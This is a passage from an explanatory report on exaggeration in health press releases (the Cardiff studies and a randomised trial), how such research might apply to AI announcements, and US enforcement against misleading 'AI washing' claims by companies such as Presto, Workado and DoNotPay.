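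When a press release contained an exaggerated causal claim, 81 percent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Sumner and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of roughly 20. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3, with an exaggerated release and 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22, without one. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the odds ratio but still large, since exaggerated news was four and a half times as likely when the release contained an exaggerated claim.

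Journalists usually get the blame for exaggerated science news, but in this study Sumner and colleagues assigned much of it to universities. They did not want press officers alone to be blamed, because scientists usually help draft the releases and must approve them before they go out. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that releases about their own work were exaggerated.

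The study cannot show that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news, a point Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, made to National Geographic. A researcher prone to exaggeration may overstate the result to both the press office and reporters. The release and the story would then match even if no journalist had read the release.

### What held up in later studies

The Cardiff researchers repeated the comparison on two more sets of British releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined 534 releases from 2011 about papers in eight leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and the *Lancet*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the original study with 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time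 two people coded every item independently.

A separate Dutch team, Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), ran its own version in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), studying 129 releases from Dutch universities and university hospitals and 185 news stories.

| Releases | Type of claim | Releases with exaggeration | News with exaggeration when the release had it | News with exaggeration when the release did not |
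|---|---|---|---|---|
| British universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause from correlation | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| British universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Cause from correlation | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Humans from non-human studies | 21% | 72% | 9% |
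| Dutch universities, 2015 | Conclusion or causal claim | 20% | 92% | 6% |

The result for causal claims is the most solid because it appeared in every sample, with similar figures, and held when the coding scale changed.

The result for advice did not replicate. In the 2014–15 sample, news stories were slightly less likely to contain exaggerated advice when the press release did, but the difference could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggeration was at fault. For example, if a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of some disease and a press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much of it, the coders would have had to count the warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper. Advice written for doctors in a paper also has to change for patients reading a newspaper. The 40 percent figure from 2011 has the same weakness, so it should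 not be quoted as a rate of hype.

Exaggerated inference to humans in press releases was again linked to the same exaggeration in the news, but it became less common, falling from 36 to 21 percent of releases. Press officers and researchers had told the Cardiff group that they sometimes left out the animals to avoid revealing that their university had an animal laboratory. In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues believe this agreement explains the fall, which is plausible, although their only evidence is the timing. If they are right, much of the exaggeration that the coders recorded came from a wish to keep animal laboratories secret.

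Journal press releases contained less exaggeration than university ones, even though journals tend to involve scientists less in writing them. This is evidence against scientists' common belief that they restrain overenthusiastic press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that universities exaggerate more because they compete harder for attention, whereas reporters routinely follow the leading journals.

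### Does exaggeration win coverage?

A press officer might accept some exaggeration to get into the newspapers. The British studies tested whether exaggeration helps by comparing how many releases with and without it led to at least one news story.

| Releases | Type of claim | Made the news, with exaggeration | Made the news, without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British universities, 2011 | Advice | 59% | 52% | +7 (−6 to +21) |
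| | Cause from correlation | 57% | 50% | +7 (−9 to +22) |
| | Humans from non-human studies | 50% | 43% | +7 (−13 to +27) |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 34% | 53% | −19 (−34 to −5) |
| | Cause from correlation | 66% | 49% | +17 (−1 to +35) |
| British universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 57% | 45% | +12 (−12 to +36) |
| | Cause from correlation | 57% | 56% | +1 (−19 to +21) |
| | Humans from non-human studies | 44% | 35% | +9 (−12 to +30) |

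Seven of the eight differences favor the exaggerated releases, but the only one clearly larger than chance favors the releases without exaggeration. The Cardiff papers correctly conclude that there is no evidence that exaggeration attracts more news, but this is easy to misread as evidence that it does not. The intervals are wide enough to include a benefit that would matter to a press officer. In the Dutch study, exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. Bratton and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the country or the period. The period is the weaker explanation, because some of their British releases came from the same year as the Dutch ones.

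Comparisons of this kind also can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the story. An interesting result may get both bolder wording from the press office and more coverage. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers gave trainee journalists sets of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and asked which were newsworthy. Neither feature appeared to affect the trainees' choices, which they said depended mainly on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Working editors may choose differently, but this is the most direct evidence that bold wording does little to increase coverage.

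Caveats do not seem to deter journalists either. Sumner and colleagues combined 996 releases from universities and journals from 2011 and looked for caveats, such as a warning that the study could not prove cause. Only 14 percent of the relevant releases about correlations included one. Of the releases with a caveat, 63 percent made the news, compared with 47 percent of those without. When a release included a caveat about cause, 46 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 percent when it did not.

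### The randomised trial

To find out whether changing a release changes the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent in their health releases shortly before publication. The researchers assigned each release at random to one of four groups and returned it with suggested edits:

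- **Aligned claims (64 releases).** They matched the headline and main claim to the type of study. A correlational study got "may", "might" or "is associated with", while an experiment could keep a direct statement such as "increases".
- **A caveat or statement about cause (79 releases).** They added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, for example that it was observational and could not show that wine caused the cancers.
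- **Both changes (80 releases).**
- **Control (89 releases).** They suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press office could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two researchers who did not know which group each of the 312 releases belonged to then coded 2,257 news stories from newspapers, websites and broadcasters. Headlines were aligned in 56 percent of stories when the research team had set out to align the claims in the release, and in 52 percent when it had not, a small but statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the body of the stories, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

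These are intention-to-treat results, which compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not anybody changed the release. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also makes the result very sensitive to how many releases the suggestions changed, and in this trial the number was low. Of the 144 releases due for alignment, 55 already had suitable claims and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested a new main claim for the other 59, and press offices accepted 35. They also suggested a new headline for 22 of these, and press offices accepted nine, so the trial changed the headline of about one in 16 of the releases due for alignment.

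Press offices had become more careful before the researchers intervened. In releases about observational studies, which made up most of the sample, 70 percent of headlines were suitably cautious without a suggestion from the researchers, and 76 percent were with one. For main claims, the figures were 82 and 91 percent. Adams and colleagues think that taking part may have made the press offices careful, or that the offices that volunteered may already have been changing their habits.

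Adams and colleagues therefore also ran an as-treated analysis, which groups releases by their published wording, regardless of random assignment. The differences were much larger. News headlines were aligned in 60 percent of stories when the release was, and in 32 percent when it was not. For main claims, the figures were 67 and 39 percent. A caveat or statement about cause appeared in 20 percent of stories when the release had one, and in under 1 percent when it did not.

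The as-treated result is only correlational, like the earlier studies, because press officers and scientists decided which releases to word carefully. Shipman's objection applies again, since a careful scientist may both approve a careful release and give careful interviews. Adams and colleagues reply that the mechanism is known, because journalists read press releases. That makes a causal effect likely but does not show that it accounts for the whole 28-point gap.

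The randomised trial could not distinguish a large influence of press releases on news from a modest one. The suggestions raised the share of aligned headlines in releases by 6 points and of aligned main claims by 9. If the whole 28-point gap were causal, a rough calculation gives expected rises in the news of about 2 points (0.06 × 28) for headlines and 3 points (0.09 × 28) for main claims. The observed rises were 4 and 2 points, so the trial's small effect is compatible with a large influence.

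Oddly, the share of aligned news headlines was higher than in the control group only when releases had both changes. It was 52 percent in the control group, 49 percent with aligned claims alone, 52 percent with the added statement alone, and 62 percent with both. If careful wording in the release were enough, aligned claims alone should have raised the share too. The two changes may work better together than either does alone, or the 62 percent may be partly due to chance. Adams and colleagues had not designed the trial to be large enough to tell.

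In the trial, 55 percent of releases made the news both with and without the alignment suggestions. This result is often cited as evidence that cautious wording doesn't reduce coverage, but the two sets of releases differed so little that equal coverage was to be expected even if editors disliked caution. Coverage was also nearly equal when releases were grouped by their actual wording (the as-treated analysis), and 66 percent of releases with a caveat or statement about cause made the news, compared with 52 percent of those without. Together with the experiment on trainee journalists, these results make it unlikely that cautious wording greatly reduces coverage.

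The trial gives stronger evidence that press offices can write this way. Before it began, fewer than 10 percent of their releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause. That share was more than 30 percent in the drafts they sent to the researchers and about half in the published releases.

### Before and after the first study

The 2014 study attracted wide attention among press officers, so the Cardiff group had another way to look for change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the six months after the 2014 study's publication with releases from the same months a year earlier. The releases came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, the medical journal that had published the 2014 study. The coders worked from texts with the year removed.

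This time they counted an overstatement only if a release about a correlational study said that one thing causes, or can cause, another. They also left out every study whose own paper already made such a claim, an estimated 40 percent of the 168 papers. Among the remaining 98 releases, the rate of overstatement fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015.

The fall is barely significant. If the 98 releases were split evenly between the years, it amounts to about seven releases. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge that 2014 may simply have been a bad year, and a similar analysis of the 2011 releases, which found a rate of 19 percent, supports this suspicion. The improvement from 2011 is 6 points, well within the margin of error. Staff turnover and other criticism of health news could also have contributed.

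Overstatement in the news fell from 30 to 20 percent, which was not significant. Bratton and colleagues show why a real improvement in releases would be hard to see there. In their data, about 70 percent of stories contained an overstatement when the release did, and about 15 percent did even when the release was sound. If those rates stay fixed and releases of both kinds get equal coverage, the expected share of overstated news is:

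- **2014:** 0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72 = 19.6 + 10.8, or about 30 percent
- **2015:** 0.70 × 13 + 0.15 × 87 = 9.1 + 13.1, or about 22 percent

A fall of 15 percentage points in overstated releases thus leads to a fall of only about 8 points in overstated news stories. Some journalists tone down an overstated release and others overstate an accurate one, so each one-point fall in releases produces a fall of only 0.55 of a point (0.70 − 0.15) in the news. Even if every release were accurate, about 15 percent of stories would still contain an overstatement. The calculation assumes that the release causes the whole difference between 70 and 15 percent. If Shipman is partly right, the benefit would be even smaller.

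### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a large sample of AI press releases from universities, journals or company laboratories with the research behind them. Researchers are still using the Cardiff methods on health releases. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people who have had repeated blows to the head. They gave each causal word zero, one or two points, and 39 of the releases had a higher average than the paper's abstract. This scoring method is quick but crude, because the release with the worst score contained just one of the listed words, and "increased" earns two points whatever it describes.

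Software could make a large study of AI press releases practical. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) automated the measurement of causal exaggeration. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a program that checks releases for exaggeration by comparing them with the papers' abstracts. Both deal with health research, and a program trained to detect when "linked to" becomes "causes" would not necessarily detect when "scored 87 percent" becomes "understands".

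The closest counterpart for AI is a study of medical device marketing. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-based devices with the summaries the US regulator used to clear them for sale. For 15 devices, or 12.6 percent, the marketing used AI-related language although the summary did not mention AI and the regulator did not list the device as using it. One ultrasound system was advertised as having "cutting-edge AI", but its summary mentioned only an algorithm. Excluding 52 devices that nobody had presented as AI and eight borderline cases, the share is 15 of 59, or 25 percent.

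These figures don't measure the rate of exaggeration in the Cardiff sense. A manufacturer may have left a real AI feature out of its summary, and Clark and colleagues counted even the word "algorithm" in the marketing as a claim to use AI. They also checked only whether a product was supposed to contain AI, not whether the company exaggerated how well it worked.

Other research on how organisations communicate about AI, or use it to communicate, does not measure accuracy. In *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about working amid hype. These interviews can show what the researchers find difficult, but not how often they exaggerate. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used up to 537,413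 corporate press releases from 2022 to 2024 to estimate how many had been written with the help of a chatbot.

The announcement of that last study is a small example of what an AI version of the Cardiff research might find. The paper's title contains the words "Model-Assisted Writing", but the heading of Cell Press' release, *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, is "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024". When a person asks a chatbot to tidy a draft, the writing is AI-assisted, but few people would say that AI wrote it. The text below the heading returns to "AI-assisted writing". This single case doesn't show how common such changes are.

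Counting exaggerations in AI press releases requires a source to compare them with. The Cardiff group could always use a peer-reviewed paper. Many AI results first appear as preprints, which have not been peer reviewed and which their authors can revise after the news coverage ends. Others appear only as a post on a company's website that both reports the result and advertises the product. In such cases there may be no separate press office that could add an exaggeration, and no earlier document to check the post against. Even in medicine, where regulators require documentation, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found linked peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States.

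A study of company posts would have to compare the headline claim with the company's own test results, where it publishes them. That would reveal spin within the announcement, but not a weak baseline or an unfavorable test that the company left out.

The types of exaggeration would also differ. Few AI announcements give health advice or infer cause from a correlation. The nearest equivalent to applying results from mice to people may be applying results from one model to AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts of papers evaluating AI systems do this. A press release that copied such an abstract faithfully would pass the Cardiff test, because the exaggeration is already in the paper.

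This kind of generalisation can make AI look worse as well as better. *Frontier Lag* gives the hypothetical case of a team that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, without web search or other tools, and concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. Coders who looked only for claims that flatter AI would miss this error, so an AI study would have to score understatement as well as exaggeration.

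The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. Adams and colleagues could give press officers a simple rule because a health study's design largely determines whether "causes" is justified, and the design is easy to look up. AI studies have no equally simple feature that determines whether "scores well on a benchmark" justifies "can do the job". A workable rule might be to name the model, the test and the comparison in the first two sentences, and to say whether anyone has tried the system in real use. In the invented pharmacist example, this rule would have kept "500 multiple-choice questions" in the release and removed "understands".

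AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) already gives researchers similar advice. Its ten tips include being specific about the achievement, being clear about the limits of the experiments, and using words such as "best" and "first" only with supporting context. AIhub does not report testing whether the tips change what researchers write or what journalists publish.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that journalists reproduce the strength of the claims they receive, since reporters outside health also work under time pressure. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three US newspapers, offers tentative support. It found that stories about AI were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. It is less certain that caution would have no downside in AI announcements. The trainee journalists chose health stories by topic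 and audience, but a company announcing a model also wants to impress investors, customers and possible recruits, and no study has measured how these groups respond to a caveat.

A trial on press releases about AI would be easiest to run at university press offices and journals, because the organisers could check each release against a paper before editing it. They would need to recruit offices that had not already become careful about exaggeration, or they would again find little to correct. A trial at a company would require the company to let outsiders edit its announcements.

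## AI washing: what the law forbids and the cases brought

Several authorities can punish a company for a misleading announcement, though no outsider edits it before it goes out. In the United States, the FTC protects customers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, federal prosecutors bring criminal fraud cases, and state attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws. Most of their AI washing cases rely on rules against false advertising and fraud that are much older than AI. Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect people who spend money, so they work well against false descriptions of a product but poorly against inflated claims about where AI is heading.

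### How the FTC judges an advertisement

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The agency's test for deception dates from 1983, and its head of consumer protection, Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, still relies on it. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The seller makes a representation, or leaves out a fact that customers need.
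- The representation or omission is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that any customer lost money. It can also act on claims made to other businesses, which were the subject of seven of its eight most recent AI washing cases, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

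As the Workado order showed, a seller must also have evidence for a claim when making it, because advertising an objective fact implies a "reasonable basis" for it. In deciding how much evidence is enough, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the benefit of a true claim, the harm from a false one, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement cites a test, the seller must have at least that test. As in Intemann's argument about baby bottles, the evidence required depends partly on the harm a mistake would do.

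Sellers don't have to substantiate puffery, because it contains no claim that could be substantiated. *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (Atleson, 2025) explains that a general promise that a tool will make staff more productive may be puffery, but if a seller promises a specific gain, the FTC may ask for the supporting data. Atleson, who used to bring such cases for the FTC, adds that misleading claims about what a product will do in the future get no special protection.

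In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies the same test to AI's mistakes. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself deception, but a company may deceive its customers if it misstates how likely wrong answers are or designs the system to pursue aims users would not expect. Disclosing those aims in the fine print would not be enough.

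### What companies owe investors

Securities law forbids false or misleading statements about material facts, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The state of mind that the government must prove depends on the charge. Carelessness is enough under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers people who obtain money through such a statement when selling securities. The SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires intent or recklessness, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. A separate rule also forbids untrue statements of material fact in investment advisers' advertisements.

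A 1995 law gives forecasts extra protection in private lawsuits. Investors who sue a listed company over a forecast will usually lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and warned of the specific things that could go wrong. They will also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection does not apply to cases brought by the SEC or prosecutors, or to forecasts made in initial public offerings.

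In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, forbids "frontier developers" to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Frontier developers are companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation.

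The rule does not depend on a sale, so it can apply to a blog post or an interview that the FTC would have trouble treating as an advertisement. It covers a company's false statements about its own model whether they exaggerate the model's safety or its danger. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, even if later evidence proves the statement wrong.

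The rule's main limit is the statute's definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The rule therefore doesn't cover false statements about job losses or about a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

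### Four claims compared

The table shows how four typical claims would fare under these laws.

| Claim | What the authorities would have to show | Where they would look | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "AI" service that hidden workers run | People do the work that the company credits to software | Staff records, order logs, internal messages | Low |
| A detector sold as 98 percent accurate | The seller had no adequate test behind the figure | The seller's own results, or a new test | Fairly low |
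| A chatbot presented as safe for children | The company promised a definite kind of safety that it lacked or could not support | Advertisements, safety tests, complaints | High, and dependent on the wording |
| A forecast of human-level AI within three years | The speaker did not believe it, or hid facts that undermined it | Private messages | Very high |

### Hidden workers

Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-throughs. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology showed a transcript of the customer's speech to a worker, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. This version could not process any order without a worker. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five documents for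 selling shares that said the product eliminated "human order taking".

Presto also told investors that its system completed more than 95 percent of orders without intervention. The company counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by its own workers abroad, who intervened in every order this version handled. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70 percent of orders. From November 2021 to September 2022, all the units in restaurants ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto called "our technology" in its filings.

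The SEC had unusually good evidence against Presto. In January 2023 an executive objected that the company was quoting 95 percent accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". A stock analyst had understood the reported rates to mean that no human had intervened at all, and would have considered the truth relevant to rating the shares. The SEC charged Presto under the section that requires only carelessness, so it did not need to prove that Presto intended to deceive.

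Prosecutors allege a similar arrangement at Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to complete purchases on any retail website. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), founder Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million partly by claiming that the app worked "without human intervention". The indictment alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, that the automation rate was "effectively zero", and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing that rate. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

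Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) calls this the first case about a company's AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. In June 2026, the criminal case and the SEC's parallel civil case were both at an early stage, and a hearing in the criminal case was set for November.

Such claims are easy to prosecute because they describe the present and can be checked. The company's own records show whether a worker or software entered the order, so no one has to define intelligence or decide how good a system must be.

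Materiality is also easier to prove for investors than for customers. A shopper may not care whether a person or software fills in the checkout form, as long as the shoes arrive. But an investor who believes that software does the work will expect much higher profits as the business grows, because each extra order costs the company more if a person has to process it.

Two other cases concerned companies that claimed to use AI in ways they did not. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, claimed between 2019 and 2023 to use machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but did not have that capability. It also found that Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its platform as offering expert forecasts driven by AI. Both companies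 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto settled on the same terms, so no court has tested the SEC's findings in any of these three cases, although the SEC based them on its own investigations.

### Accuracy claims

Workado's claim about its detector of AI-written text is the clearest example of an accuracy claim that failed the substantiation rule. The company said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Mufarrige, the complaint alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, which explains why the detector scored poorly on other text.

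Accuracy of 98 percent on academic essays would not be a defense if the advertisement led bloggers and marketing firms to expect the same accuracy on their own text, because the FTC considers what a reasonable customer would understand. A claim limited to academic essays would have been much easier to defend.

Mufarrige's speech is less precise than the complaint. In it, Mufarrige rounds the advertised 98.3 percent up to "nearly 99%" and says the product's "true accuracy" was no better than a coin flip, though a footnote explains that the low figure applied only to non-academic text.

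DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The slogan alone might have passed as puffery, but the company also promised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired or retained any lawyers. The agency only had to show that the company had promised the quality of a lawyer's work without checking for it, not that the documents were bad.

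Mistakes were more dangerous at Evolv, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made deceptive claims about how well the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In one school the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement forbade unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Inflated claims about what the scanners could detect also overstated how safe they made a school, so a school that believed the advertisements could have relaxed its other checks.

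States can also bring such cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement the system makes up). Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them.

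A company needs a lot of evidence to claim such a low error rate. If it checks *n* randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support "fewer than one in 100,000", it would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors.

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Because the investigation concerned an omission, a company that had made no claim about accuracy could have faced the same charge.

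### Safety for children

The claim "safe for children" is harder to judge than an accuracy figure because it can mean many things. A parent might take it to mean that a chatbot never discusses suicide methods, that it does so less often than a search engine, or that the company has tried to prevent such discussions. A court would look for specific promises and compare them with what the company knew.

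In 2024, the FTC brought a case against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. NGL had claimed that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying, and the agency alleged that this was false. The FTC (2025) reports that the settlement banned the company and its founders from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

The suits against OpenAI are much broader. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026) lists the eight as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI misled adults about the risks of ChatGPT and exposed children to dangerous conversations. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged suicidal behavior, gave potentially dangerous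 medical advice and reinforced paranoid thinking.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). "Industry-leading" would be hard to test without knowing which protections the company means and how it compared them with its rivals'.

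To win a deception claim, the states would have to identify what OpenAI told the public about safety and show that it was false, unsupported or misleading because it left something out. Proof that ChatGPT harmed people would not be enough, because a product can be dangerous even when its maker described it accurately, and other laws cover that situation. The most useful evidence would be internal test results or complaints that contradicted a public assurance. The FTC began gathering this kind of information in September 2025, when it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how they evaluate and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

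### Forecasts of human-level AI

Suppose the head of an AI company says in an interview that AI will match human abilities within three years. The FTC would first need to connect the remark to something the company was selling. It would then have to establish what the remark meant, because experts disagree on how to define human-level AI. The company could cite researchers who expect the same thing, which would make it hard to show that the forecast had no reasonable basis. The legal test is what evidence the speaker had at the time, so waiting to see whether the forecast comes true would not help.

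An investor would face similar problems and would also have to overcome the legal protections for forecasts and opinions. The best evidence would be a private message in which the executive admitted to expecting human-level AI in 20 years. Few people write such messages, and many people who make bold forecasts probably believe them.

A forecast is easier to challenge legally when it includes a claim about the present. Fleischaker (2026), in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later*, advises companies to distinguish saying "we are working on" a feature from saying the product already has it. Predicting a successful truck would have carried little legal risk for the founder of Nikola, an electric-truck maker, but the company released a video in which a prototype appeared to be driving along a road when it was rolling down a slope. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle SEC charges over the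 video and other misleading statements.

A forecast such as "we will have human-level AI in three years" is almost impossible to prosecute. If the company supports it by saying "our system already does the work of our engineers", an investigator could check that claim. The law therefore has least to offer on the forecasts that may matter most to how people judge the risks of AI.

### Supplying others with deceptive material

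A company can break section 5 by giving another business the means to deceive people, even if it deceives no one directly. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. In a 1963 case that Mufarrige cites, a court upheld an FTC order against a manufacturer that had supplied shops with deceptive price lists.

In September 2024 the FTC applied this idea to Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The complaint alleged that the tool added details unrelated to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The commissioners approved the case three to two, and Rytr accepted an order not to sell any service for generating reviews.

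The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after the White House had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to review decisions that might burden innovation. By then Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case, was chairman. The agency now said the complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that Rytr supplied deceptive marketing material, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known that particular customers would use it to break the law.

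The reversal narrowed the FTC's approach to AI tools that people might misuse, but it did not weaken the rule against AI washing. The agency had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do.

In May 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a settlement with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices, that they would use this voice data to target local advertisements, and that the people had agreed to it. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that the firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a much higher price.

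The FTC charged the two smaller firms with deceiving customers and giving Cox misleading marketing material. DLA Piper notes that the second charge was the traditional use of means and instrumentalities liability that the agency had endorsed when it dropped the Rytr order. PPC Land dates the final orders to August 26, 2026.

The false claim may have affected more people than the customers who paid for the service. Anyone who believed the sales pitch would have concluded that phones and televisions were listening to private conversations, so exaggerating what the service could do also exaggerated a danger to the public.

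### What the companies paid

The amounts in the table come from settlements and court orders. A judgment can be much larger than the amount paid, because courts often suspend part of it when the defendants cannot pay.

| Company | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Settled with the SEC, March 2024 | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Settled with the SEC, March 2024 | $175,000 penalty |
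| Pieces Technologies | Settled with Texas, September 2024 | None |
| Evolv | Settled with the FTC, November 2024 | None; some schools could cancel contracts |
| Presto | Settled with the SEC, January 2025 | None |
| DoNotPay | Final FTC order, early 2025 | $193,000 |
| Workado | Final FTC order, August 2025 | None; the company had to notify customers |
| Air AI | Settled with the FTC, 2026 | $18 million judgment; amount paid not reported by DiResta |
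| Cox Media Group and two partners | Final FTC orders, August 2026 | $880,000 from Cox and $25,000 from each partner, $930,000 in all |
| Nate | Criminal and civil cases pending in June 2026 | None |

Presto paid nothing, although investors had put about $65 million into two share sales while the company was making misleading statements. The SEC (2025) attributes this to the company's cooperation and the corrections it made during the investigation. The order itself also mentions Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

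The payments the FTC obtains are small partly because its power to collect money is limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the agency had used for most of its refunds did not authorise them for violations of section 5. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks Congress to restore the power. Until then, as DLA Piper explains, the agency must win a final order against a company such as Cox in its own proceedings and then sue in federal court for the money. A settlement avoids both steps, which gives the company some bargaining power over the amount.

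Schemes that promise customers an income have produced the largest judgments. Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that it said could replace customer-service staff. The FTC also accused it of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The settlement bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities.

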